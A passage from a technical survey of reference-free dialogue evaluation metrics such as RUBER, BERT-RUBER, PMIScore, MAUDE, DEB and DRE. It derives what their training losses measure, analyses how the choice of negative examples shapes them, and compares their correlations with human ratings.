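J = max{0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻)}

This is a hinge loss, and Δ is the margin by which the real reply should outscore the random one. With Δ = 0.5, if the real reply scores 0.8 and the random one 0.6, the loss is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.3, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. If the random reply scores 0.2, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is 0 and the network stays as it is. RUBER used a margin of 0.05, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would already give a loss of 0. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loss, with a margin of 0.5, to the distances between context and reply vectors.

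J depends only on the difference between two scores for the same query, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give the same loss as 0.4 and 0.2. The loss therefore does not make scores comparable across queries, which is a disadvantage when a test pools replies to many queries.

### What the score measures

If we instead use the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, we can calculate exactly what the best possible scorer would output. Suppose there is one random reply for every real one, and the score is the scorer's estimate of the probability that a pair is real. The loss is then −log s(q, r) for a real pair and −log(1 − s(q, r⁻)) for a random one.

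Let p(r|q) be the probability that people give reply r to query q, and p(r) the probability of that reply over all queries. For a given query, r turns up as the real reply with probability p(r|q) and as the random one with probability p(r). Its average contribution to the loss is therefore

−p(r|q) log s − p(r) log(1 − s)

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means p(r|q)/s = p(r)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

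s = p(r|q) / (p(r|q) + p(r))

The score s depends only on the ratio p(r|q)/p(r), which is how many times more common the reply is after this query than in general. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(r) gives s = ratio/(ratio + 1). The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the query and reply. PMI is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they occur together less often. It also equals log(s/(1 − s)), so either the score or PMI can be computed from the other.

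Levy and Goldberg derived this result for pairs of words and their neighbours in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. With k negatives for each real pair, they get PMI − log k instead, which lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) gives the same formula and also treats the training as fitting a classifier that separates real pairs from independent ones.

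The derivation assumes the scorer can give every pair its ideal score. In practice, most sentences occur only once in a collection, so the network has to generalize from similar ones. Levy and Goldberg also show that when a model is too small to fit every pair, errors on frequent pairs increase the loss more than errors on rare ones. A dialogue scorer should therefore be more accurate on common exchanges than on unusual ones.

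Here are four replies to "When does the film start?", with invented probabilities. The film starts at eight.

| Reply | Probability after any query | Probability after this query | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.67 |
| "At eight." | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| "At nine." | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 40 | 0.98 |
| "I take a size nine." | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

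The shoe-size reply correctly gets a very low score. The generic reply "I'm not sure" scores lower than "At eight", even though people give it twice as often after this query, because it is also common after other queries. A scorer that used p(r|q) alone would rank it first.

But the false answer scores 0.98, almost as high as the true one, and the true one scores higher only because, in these invented numbers, more films start at eight than at nine. If this film started at nine, the scores would be the same, so the wrong answer would score higher. A system that doesn't know the time would also score better by guessing than by admitting it. The scorer has learned which replies tend to follow a query, not which are true. More training data would make its estimates of the ratios more precise, but they still wouldn't include this film's start time. The time might appear in an earlier turn, but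 RUBER's scorer does not use earlier turns.

The same property is an advantage on open-ended turns. Replies that accept a movie invitation and replies that decline it are both much more common after such an invitation than elsewhere, so both can score close to 1.

RUBER's score cannot be read this way, because RUBER is trained with a hinge loss. In the example, training draws "At eight" as the real reply and "At nine" as the random one 2.5 times as often as the reverse. The average loss therefore falls as the score of "At eight" rises above that of "At nine", until the gap equals the margin Δ. Beyond that point, the more frequent draw has zero loss while the loss on the reverse draw keeps growing, so the best gap for this pair is exactly Δ. For "At eight" and "I'm not sure", the more frequent draw is 50 times as common as the reverse, but the best gap is still Δ, so the size of the gap does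 not show how much more typical one reply is than the other.

These ideal gaps also conflict. If "At eight" leads "At nine" by Δ, and "At nine" leads "I'm not sure" by Δ, then "At eight" leads "I'm not sure" by 2Δ. Gao and Zhou (2012) use a conflict of this kind to analyze ranking in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*. They measure ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They prove that minimizing the hinge loss over pairs does not guarantee the best possible AUC, even with unlimited data, whereas minimizing a logistic loss over pairs does. The theorem is about worst cases, so it doesn't show that RUBER ranks replies badly. It does mean that a RUBER score of 0.8 is neither a probability nor a known function of PMI.

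### Better vectors in BERT-RUBER

In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (2019), Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues replaced RUBER's fixed word vectors with BERT's context-dependent ones, creating what is known as BERT-RUBER. They also tried simpler ways of making a sentence vector, including max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, and mean pooling, which takes the average. They trained each version with either RUBER's ranking loss or cross-entropy.

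The scorers learned from about 22,000 query-reply pairs in DailyDialog. A chatbot trained on a separate part of DailyDialog then wrote 300 replies, and three online workers rated each one from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The Pearson correlations with these ratings were as follows:

| Sentence vector | Fixed word vectors, ranking loss | Fixed word vectors, cross-entropy | BERT, ranking loss | BERT, cross-entropy |
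|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Max pooling | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mean pooling | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

RUBER's own design, at the top left, reached 0.28. Changing only the word vectors raised this to 0.38, but this gain is less certain than it looks, since Spearman's correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. The best combination reached 0.55, with a Spearman correlation of 0.45. BERT did better in all six comparisons.

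With 300 replies, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.17 to 0.38 for the Pearson correlation of 0.28 and 0.47 to 0.62 for the correlation of 0.55, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best of twelve designs using the same replies they used to measure the improvement.

Cross-entropy gives a score that can be read as a probability, which makes it easier to interpret than a score trained with the ranking loss. But it beat the ranking loss only with max pooling and lost the other four comparisons, so a score that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily follow human ratings more closely.

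In one rated exchange, a shopper asked "Can I try this one on?", and all three workers gave full marks to the reply "Yes, of course." In another, a hotel's luggage desk offered help, and the workers gave only one or two points to "No, it was nothing to leave." Anyone can rate these replies without knowing anything about the shop or the hotel. The correlations therefore show how well the scorers judge whether a reply is appropriate, but they are little evidence of how the scorers handle false answers.

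### Estimating mutual information directly

*PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) trains a scorer to output PMI itself, which the paper proposes as a measure of engagement. In its opening example, one speaker says their presentation was a disaster, and the other replies that the traffic was awful. That reply would be at least as likely after many other remarks, so its PMI is low.

Their method puts the context and the reply into a prompt for a language model, which turns the pair into one vector. The language model stays fixed, and training changes only a small network that computes the score s from this vector. Training maximizes

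(average of s over real pairs) − (average of eˢ over mismatched pairs)

The reason for this choice becomes clear if we again consider a single reply r to a context c. It contributes p(r|c)·s − p(r)·eˢ, which is largest when p(r|c) = p(r)·eˢ, or

s = log(p(r|c) / p(r))

This is the PMI, which for the four replies about the film is 0.69, 4.61, 3.69 and −2.30, in table order. "At eight" and "At nine" are now 0.92 apart instead of about 0.01, because PMI does not squeeze high values together as the sigmoid does. The ranking is unchanged, so the false answer still scores well above "I'm not sure."

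Guo and colleagues point out that a reply that suits every context equally well has a PMI of zero. Their argument that a reply copied from the context would also score low, because it adds no information, does not follow from the formula. PMI measures how strongly two texts are associated, and a sentence is strongly associated with its own repetition. Suppose one listener in a thousand repeats "My presentation was a disaster" back to the speaker, and the sentence makes up one in ten million replies overall. The ratio of these two probabilities is 10,000, so the copy scores higher than most sincere answers. Zhao and colleagues report a related problem in small scorers trained on context-reply pairs, which handle good replies well but are vulnerable to misleading ones, such as wrong replies that share words with the context.

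To test the estimates against known values, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 contexts and 20 replies and fixed the probability of every combination. They drew 5,000 pairs and had a language model paraphrase them. In one version, contexts and replies were matched by topic. With vectors from Qwen3-8B, the largest language model in the test, the estimates for this version had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true PMI. The mean squared error was 0.34, which corresponds to an error of about a factor of 1.8 in the ratio. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation was only 0.47. Real conversation has far more than 400 combinations, so the method would probably do worse there.

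The researchers then trained the scorer on 3,000 real context-reply pairs in English and 3,000 in Chinese. They measured how often it ranked a real reply above a mismatched one (the AUC), and how well its scores followed human ratings of relevance for 375 English and 1,589 Chinese replies. They compared it with four alternatives:

- MINE estimates mutual information with a slightly different loss.
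- InfoNCE trains the scorer to pick the real reply from a list.
- KDE estimates how densely the vectors of real and mismatched pairs are packed around a given pair.
- MEEP prompts a language model to give a score and involves no training.

The table averages the results over six language models.

| Method | English AUC | English, Spearman with ratings | Chinese AUC | Chinese, Spearman with ratings |
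|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIScore | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MINE | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| KDE | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| MEEP | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

PMIScore has the best average in every column, but its lead over MINE is small. The difference of 0.02 in the English correlations is less than the spread of 0.03 to 0.10 reported for individual language models. KDE followed the English ratings more closely with two of the six models. MEEP's poor results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about LLM judges in general.

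The comparison also omits the ordinary logistic loss, whose output can be converted into PMI too, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new loss improves on the one in BERT-RUBER. Changing the language model had a larger effect than most changes of loss. PMIScore's English correlation rose from 0.29 with Qwen3-0.6B to 0.47 with Qwen3-8B, while InfoNCE reached 0.41 with the larger model.

In English, PMIScore ranked the real reply above a mismatched one 92% of the time (its AUC), yet its correlation with human ratings was only 0.41. Most mismatched replies came from unrelated conversations and were easy to reject. Success on the training task is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can judge replies that are all at least roughly on topic.

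### Conversations unlike the training data

A trained scorer may also do worse on conversations that differ from those it learned from. Tao and colleagues tested their Douban scorer on replies from Baidu Tieba, another Chinese forum, without retraining it. Pearson's correlation for the reference-free half fell from 0.41 to 0.29. Human raters agreed about equally well on both forums, so noisier ratings don't explain the drop. It might be due to chance, since one test had 300 replies and the other 150.

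*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* provides a much broader test, with 23 scorers and 10 sets of rated replies. The table gives Pearson's correlation on single replies for four trained reference-free scorers and, for comparison, two measures that need a reference.

| Scorer | Training conversations | TopicalChat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
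| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| GRADE | DailyDialog | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| USR | TopicalChat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| DEB | Reddit and an extended DailyDialog | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| METEOR | none | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | – |
| BERTScore | none | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.37 | – |

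In PersonaChat, two strangers play assigned characters and get to know each other. ConvAI2 is based on PersonaChat. TopicalChat conversations discuss interesting facts. FED has longer conversations, including some with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku, but it has no reference answers.

MAUDE most clearly shows the expected drop on data unlike its training data. It reached 0.35 on PersonaChat and ConvAI2, which resemble its training data, and stayed near zero on TopicalChat, DailyDialog and FED. But GRADE, which was trained on DailyDialog, did twice as well on ConvAI2 as on DailyDialog itself, though it reached 0.60 and 0.68 on two other sets of replies to DailyDialog contexts.

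All three sets used conversations from the same collection, so the difference must come from the replies or the ratings. The replies in the two easier sets came mostly from a simple generator, and one set also included human replies. One of the sets had ratings only for coherence. A set that mixes obviously bad replies with good ones is easier to rank than one in which most replies are plausible. A developer who tests a scorer on an old chatbot's replies may therefore overestimate how well it will judge a better chatbot.

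The study also supports the switch to BERT. When both metrics were trained on DailyDialog, BERT-RUBER's blended score had a higher correlation than RUBER's on each of six test sets with references. RUBER's correlation was only −0.08 on the DailyDialog replies, even though it was trained on that dataset.

ADEM, which is also given a reference, transferred badly too. Its correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.15, compared with 0.44 in the original test by Lowe and colleagues. Adding a reference therefore does not ensure that a trained scorer will work on new conversations.

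GRADE dropped to 0.13 on FED, and USR to 0.11. Contexts in FED average 87 words, compared with 23 in ConvAI2. The systems that wrote the replies in FED were also stronger, so length may not be the only cause. But when the study grouped replies by context length, many of the BERT-based scorers did worse as the context grew.

BERTScore and METEOR, the two measures without dialogue training, did best on Twitter, where both beat every reference-free scorer in the study, including those left out of the table. METEOR also beat three of the four trained scorers on TopicalChat. The replies in both sets came from fairly simple systems, and the study suggests that comparing words is enough to identify the irrelevant ones. On ConvAI2 and DailyDialog, where stronger systems wrote the replies, the best reference-free scorers did much better than BERTScore and METEOR.

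Given these results, a developer has reason to keep a reference-based measure for a new domain, at least until they have trained a scorer on conversations from that domain. Retraining requires recorded conversations but no ratings, and PMIScore used only 3,000 pairs per language.

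## How the choice of wrong replies shapes the scorer

A scorer trained with negative sampling learns only the differences between real replies and the wrong replies it trains on. Most of the scorers in the previous section used randomly drawn replies as the wrong ones. Nearly all of these are too easy to reject, and a few are acceptable replies.

### Negatives that are too easy

Suppose one recorded reply in 200 is about films. In a conversation about a film, a scorer that accepts all replies about films and no others will reject 99.5% of random negatives and accept most real replies. Only one negative in 200 can train it to reject a reply that is about films but doesn't fit the conversation, such as "The film was three hours long" in response to an invitation to see one.

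Chatbots usually stay on topic, so their mistakes tend to be of the kind such a scorer misses. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, sorted on-topic wrong replies into seven types:

- a wrong person or thing
- a wrong time or tense
- contradictory or stray details
- a line that belongs to the other speaker
- a failure to address what was just said
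- an unsuitable tone or purpose
- poor grammar

In one example, an interviewer asks what starting salary the applicant expects, and the applicant answers, "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary." The reply is on topic, but it would make sense only from the employer.

### Negatives that are good replies

The sampler can also draw an acceptable reply, which training then labels as wrong. This is called a false negative. Suppose two people in the data answer a cinema invitation with "Sure, what's on?", and the sampler attaches the same answer to three other cinema invitations as a negative. The answer now appears five times after such an invitation, labelled right twice and wrong three times. With the logistic loss, its best score is 2/5, so the scorer learns to reject a good reply.

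In general, if the sampler picks reply r as a negative for context c with probability q(r|c), the best score is

s = p(r|c) / (p(r|c) + q(r|c))

This is the formula from the previous section with q(r|c) in place of p(r). When negatives are drawn at random, q is tiny for any specific reply, so the sampling mainly harms generic replies such as "I'm not sure." The danger is greater when the sampler selects negatives that resemble the real reply, because those are often good replies too.

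False negatives, acceptable replies labelled as wrong, seem to be fairly rare among randomly drawn replies. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) left out short generic replies and had people check 500 random negatives. The checkers confirmed 95% as irrelevant, so up to 5% may have been acceptable. Gupta and colleagues warn that when a search engine retrieves negatives for their similarity to the context, a better search can bring in more false negatives.

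### Picking harder negatives from recorded conversations

PONE, a scorer by Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, prefers negatives that resemble the real reply. It draws a set of candidates at random, represents each as the average of its BERT word vectors, and picks candidate nᵢ with probability

P(nᵢ) = e^(cos(r, nᵢ)/t) / Σⱼ e^(cos(r, nⱼ)/t)

where r is the real reply. A low temperature t strengthens the preference for similar candidates. At t = 0.1, a candidate with a cosine of 0.9 is e², or 7.4, times as likely to be the choice as one with a cosine of 0.7.

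In one example, the real reply forecasts a week of rain. For a wrong reply, a random draw produced "It has been conquered by many people in history", while PONE's sampler produced "It may rain again later today." PONE's reply is harder to reject, but probably a false negative, since it would answer most questions about the weather.

PONE also adds positives by having a chatbot write five more replies to each query and at first labelling them all as right. Because some are bad, the scorer relabels them and is trained again, until the labels stop changing. In four tests of 100 chatbot replies each, the average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.37 for BERT-RUBER, 0.42 with the harder negatives alone, 0.48 with the unfiltered extra positives alone and 0.50 for the full PONE method. The extra positives therefore helped more than the harder negatives. The scorer may have learned from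 them that a query can have several right answers. But similar chatbots wrote the test replies, so training on machine-written text may also have helped.

GRADE (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) combines BERT with a graph of how the topics of the context and the reply are related. Half of its wrong replies come from a search for utterances that share words with the real reply. GRADE takes the middle result, which presumably avoids near-copies of the real reply. For the other half, it draws 1,000 utterances, finds the five whose vectors are closest to the real reply's, and picks one of them.

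When Huang and colleagues replaced these negatives with random ones, the average correlation on DailyDialog fell from 0.28 to 0.22. Removing the topic graph lowered it only to 0.25. Of the two systems tested, the harder negatives helped only with the one that composes its own sentences, where they raised Pearson's correlation from 0.24 to 0.36. The correlation stayed at 0.23 for the system that retrieves replies from human conversations. GRADE also gave a high score to an on-topic reply that answered an earlier utterance instead of the last one.

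### Making negatives by corrupting replies

In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) made some of the negatives for MAUDE by shuffling, dropping or repeating words in the real reply. They also used unrelated replies as negatives, some written by people, some paraphrased by machine translation into another language and back, and some written by a chatbot for a different context. They used paraphrases of the real reply as extra positives.

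They trained MAUDE on each group of negatives separately and then on both. These are its average scores on PersonaChat:

| Reply | Trained on corrupted words | Trained on unrelated replies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Real reply with words shuffled | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Real reply with words repeated | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated human reply | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
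| Unrelated chatbot reply | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot's reply to this context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

After training only on replies with corrupted words, MAUDE scored an unrelated reply almost as high as the real one, because it had learned to check word order but not whether the reply fit the conversation. Training on both corrupted and unrelated replies let it detect both faults, but the gap between its scores for real and unrelated human replies fell to 0.29, from 0.40 with unrelated replies alone.

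The last row suggests a less obvious problem. Even after training on both groups, MAUDE scored a chatbot's reply to the right context slightly below an unrelated human sentence. The chatbot may have been poor, but its replies also scored about half as high as people's when both were unrelated to the context. Its text appeared in training only as a negative example, so MAUDE probably learned to recognise its style, which is a serious fault in a scorer meant for judging chatbots.

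### DailyDialog++ and DEB

Sai and colleagues had people write the wrong replies. Their dataset, DailyDialog++, adds five acceptable replies to each of 19,071 contexts from DailyDialog. For 11,429 of these, it also has five adversarial replies, which share words or themes with the context but are wrong. The writers chose words from the context and used either those words or their synonyms, antonyms, homonyms and associated words. Two other people then removed or rewrote any reply that was acceptable or borderline, and one more person made a final check.

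In one context, a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute and calls it a piece of cake. An acceptable reply is "Start your timer, here we go." The adversarial replies include "Push up the window and look out for a minute."

The main test gives a scorer five acceptable and five wrong replies per context and counts a score above 0.5 as acceptance, so a scorer that accepts everything gets 50%. Sai and colleagues tested several existing scorers and a new one, DEB, which is a BERT model. They trained DEB further on 727 million context-reply pairs from Reddit and an equal number of random negatives, and then on DailyDialog++. The table shows accuracy in percent, first after training with random negatives and then after training with both random and adversarial negatives. BERT-RUBER here refers only to the scorer's reference-free half.

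| Scorer | Random-trained, random test | Random-trained, adversarial test | Trained on both, random test | Trained on both, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 74.7 | 60.1 | 73.9 | 86.6 |
| RUBER | 78.2 | 65.0 | 75.1 | 83.9 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 | 68.9 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| DEB | 88.3 | 66.8 | 88.7 | 92.7 |

Every scorer trained on random negatives lost between 13 and 22 points on the adversarial replies. DEB, the best on random negatives, lost the most. It still accepted 88% of the good replies but rejected only 46% of the adversarial ones.

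The Reddit stage, which used hundreds of millions of conversations, raised BERT's accuracy on random negatives from 72.7% to 84.2%. Accuracy on adversarial negatives rose only from 58.1% to 59.8%, because the negatives in the Reddit data were also easy.

A few adversarial examples helped far more. When Sai and colleagues added 1% of the adversarial examples to the training data, about 100 contexts with five replies each, DEB's rejection rate for adversarial replies rose from 46% to 71%. But when they trained RUBER-Large on adversarial replies alone, it reached 90.5% on the adversarial test and fell to 64.0% on the random one, probably because its training data no longer included plainly irrelevant replies.

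Part of the recovery may come from learning how these particular people write wrong replies. People wrote the adversarial replies for training and testing under the same instructions. Those replies average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the acceptable ones, so a scorer could gain some accuracy from length alone. DEB had the same kind of gap as MAUDE. After training on random negatives, all of them ordinary sentences, it accepted 69% of good replies whose words the researchers had jumbled.

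### Whether harder negatives bring scores closer to human ratings

On 500 replies from five chatbots, DEB's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, although it had trained only on random negatives. Without the Reddit pretraining, the correlation was 0.30. This pretraining hardly helped against adversarial replies but helped a great deal with real chatbots, so a good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other.

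Gupta and colleagues trained BERT scorers on different kinds of negatives, together with random ones, and tested them on both DailyDialog++ and 1,500 human ratings of replies, most of them from chatbots. They also had language models write negatives in two ways. Mask-and-fill blanks out words in a real reply, an earlier utterance or a retrieved reply, and a model fills the gaps as if the text belonged to an unrelated conversation. In one example, a hotel guest says "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage." Key-sem has a model reply to an unrelated conversation using keywords from the original conversation or words related to them. For a question about how long it took to get a licence, the model wrote "We will bring our license and documents."

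| Negatives | Accuracy, adversarial test (%) | Accuracy, random test (%) | Spearman with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.8 | 89.3 | 0.31 |
| Similar to the real reply | 79.1 | 89.3 | 0.32 |
| Similar to the context | 84.4 | 87.7 | 0.35 |
| Real reply edited by rules | 77.2 | 88.6 | 0.39 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5 | 88.3 | 0.36 |
| Key-sem | 87.0 | 89.3 | 0.40 |
| Written by people | 91.2 | 88.0 | 0.37 |

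The human-written negatives raised accuracy on the adversarial test by 13 points but the correlation only from 0.31 to 0.37. The rules, which swap names, pronouns and numbers or add a "not", did not improve adversarial accuracy but produced the second-best correlation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real systems contradict themselves and get details wrong more often than the human-written negatives do. If so, the most useful negatives resemble the mistakes of the systems under test, and developers will have to replace them as those mistakes change.

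Negatives similar to the real reply, the kind PONE and GRADE use, brought almost no improvement here. *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports the same weakness and attributes it to the limited pool of replies to choose from. In a small collection, even the closest match may be easy to recognize as wrong.

Lee and colleagues avoid that limit by having the language model GPT-3 write negatives after seeing a few human-written examples. A BERT scorer ranked the right reply above five adversarial ones in 67% of DailyDialog++ contexts when trained on random negatives, 94% when trained on GPT-3's negatives and 95% when trained on human-written ones. GPT-3 needed examples from only nine contexts to write negatives that brought the scorer to 94%. The 2021 paper *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* instead generates negatives by having the model DialoGPT answer a garbled version of the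 conversation.

An earlier line from the same dialogue can serve as a negative without any new writing. It is fluent and on topic, but normally wrong as the next reply. Lee and colleagues added such a line to the candidate replies in a PersonaChat test. A scorer trained on random negatives had ranked the right reply first 82% of the time among random candidates, but with the earlier line added, this fell to 32%. Training on negatives from GPT-3 raised it to 68%, but lowered the result on random candidates to 77%. Lines from later in the dialogue would be riskier negatives, since some of them could also have been good next replies.

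### DRE: a small scorer alongside a language model

DRE, by Zhao and colleagues, uses adversarial negatives to train a scorer of 66 million parameters that advises a much larger language model. The small scorer learns to place acceptable replies near the context and adversarial ones far from it. It outputs a distance d, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a probability p that the reply is acceptable. DRE puts both in the language model's prompt, and then multiplies the language model's score by a coefficient based on

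1 − d + p

If d is 0.2 and p is 0.9, this is 1.7 and raises the score. If d is 0.8 and p is 0.1, it is 0.3 and lowers it.

GPT-4 and the small scorer make different mistakes. On DailyDialog++, GPT-4 rejected 97% of the adversarial replies but accepted only 80% of the good ones, while the small scorer rejected 90% and accepted 92%. Adding a large language model to the small scorer improved its correlation with human ratings only slightly. On 600 rated replies, the small scorer alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.73. Adding Claude 3, which reached 0.67 alone, raised it to 0.75, and adding GPT-3.5, which reached 0.45 alone, raised it to 0.74.

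This comparison favours the small scorer because the rated replies came from a test set of good and adversarial replies much like its training data. The language models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much current ones would gain from such help.

### Faults that better negatives do not fix

Some faults come from a lack of positive examples. When one speaker asks "Will you join us for the concert?" and the other answers "It is supposed to rain this week", most people would understand a probable no. All the scorers that Gupta and colleagues examined tended to score such indirect replies low. Harder negatives could make this worse, since they train a scorer to give low scores to replies that do not address the question directly.

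Whether a scorer can learn to catch false statements depends on whether it has information that contradicts them. If an earlier turn mentions the nine o'clock showing, training on wrong replies with altered times can teach a scorer to notice that "At eight" contradicts it. *FineD-Eval* (2022) describes DEAM, a scorer of whole conversations that trains on contradictions of this kind. General knowledge can help too. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a traveller back from Paris praises the Great Wall. The probability from DRE's small scorer, rescaled to five points, was 3.4 for this reply and 3.7 for a sensible one, but DRE as a whole gave them 1.2 and 4.8.

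Negatives made by altering the time can make the scorer worse if nobody has mentioned when the film starts. In the previous section's example, people answered "At eight" with probability 0.01 and "At nine" with probability 0.004. If a program makes negatives by swapping the two times, "At nine" appears as a negative with probability 0.01 and "At eight" with probability 0.004. The best scores are then 0.01/0.014 = 0.71 for eight and 0.004/0.014 = 0.29 for nine, whereas with random negatives both were almost 1. A scorer trained on these harder negatives learns to reject the less common time, even for a film that starts at nine.

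## Combining the reference and the context in one score

A context score rates "At eight" and "At nine" almost the same, and a reference score penalizes a good acceptance when the recorded reply is a refusal. Because the two fail in different cases, a score that uses both should be wrong less often. The size of the improvement depends on the rule that combines them, which researchers can set in advance or fit to human ratings.

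### RUBER's blending rules

RUBER's reference part is the cosine between pooled word vectors, and its context part is the network trained with negative sampling. Their scores have different ranges, so Tao and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1:

s̃ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

s_min and s_max are that part's lowest and highest scores. For example, if the cosines run from 0.4 to 0.9, a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If a and b are the two rescaled scores, the blended score is their minimum, maximum, arithmetic mean (a + b)/2 or geometric mean √(ab).

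Suppose a hotel guest asks "Can we swim now?" and the reference answer is "Yes, the pool is open until eight," which is true. Here are four replies with invented scores.

| Reply | Reference score | Context score | Minimum | Maximum | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the pool's open until eight." | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Sure, just shower first." | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
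| "No, the pool is not open until eight." | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| "My brother plays the drums." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The minimum gives the good reply about the shower a score close to that of the reply about the drums, because it keeps only the low reference score. Both means give it a higher score, though the geometric mean penalizes the gap between the two scores more.

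The maximum gives the shower reply a fair score, but it also gives a high score to any reply that does well on just one part. Pooled vectors ignore word order, so "Until eight open is pool the, yes" has a cosine of 1 with the reference. The maximum would give it a perfect score whatever its context score.

The false reply scores at least as high as the shower reply on both parts, so any rule that never lowers the blend when a part rises will rank the false reply at least as high. Changing the weights doesn't help unless one of them is negative. The reference contains the fact that exposes the error, but the cosine reduces the comparison to 0.7 before the blending starts.

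Rescaling also means that the wider a part's range, the less a given difference in its raw score counts in the arithmetic mean. If the minimum and maximum come from the replies under test, adding one odd reply with a cosine of −0.1 would double the range in the example above from 0.5 to 1. Every difference between two cosines would then count half as much, which could change how the other replies rank even though their raw scores haven't changed.

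### RUBER against nine raters

Tao and colleagues tested the blend on 300 randomly chosen samples from Douban. They used two dialogue systems, one that retrieved existing replies by keyword and reranked them using hand-designed features, and a neural network that generated replies. Nine volunteers rated each reply 0 (bad), 1 (borderline) or 2 (good). The table gives the correlations with these ratings and, in the last two rows, the correlations between raters.

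| Score | Retrieval, Pearson | Retrieval, Spearman | Generative, Pearson | Generative, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| RUBER, reference part | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| RUBER, context part | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Blend: minimum | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blend: geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
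| Blend: arithmetic mean | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Blend: maximum | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Two raters, average pair | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Two raters, closest pair | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Most of the blend's success comes from the context part. Adding the reference raised Pearson's correlation by only 0.03 on the retrieval system and 0.04 on the generative one. The paper's p-values compare each correlation with zero, so they don't show whether the blend reliably beats the context part.

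Averaging helps when the two parts make different errors. If the rescaled scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ with each other, their mean has this correlation with the ratings:

(r_reference + r_context) / √(2(1 + ρ))

On the retrieval system, the numerator is 0.28 + 0.43 = 0.71, and the mean beats the context score alone only if ρ is below about 0.39. Because the reference score is the weaker of the two, the mean would have been worse than the context score alone if the two scores had mostly agreed.

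The minimum did nearly as well as the means, even though it gives low scores to good replies that differ from the reference. This is possibly because these early systems wrote many bad replies, which a strict rule usually scores correctly. The minimum would be a worse choice for a system whose replies are mostly good.

In one of the paper's examples, the query is "It seems very near" and the reference is "Where are you?" The generative system answered "I also think it's near" and the retrieval system answered "Where are you from?" Both replies got an average human rating of 1.78 out of 2, but BLEU-2 gave both zero. On the same 2-point scale, the retrieved reply scored 1.15 on the context part and 1.78 on the reference part, for an arithmetic mean of 1.47, compared with 1.71 for the generated reply.

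#### What "near-human" means here

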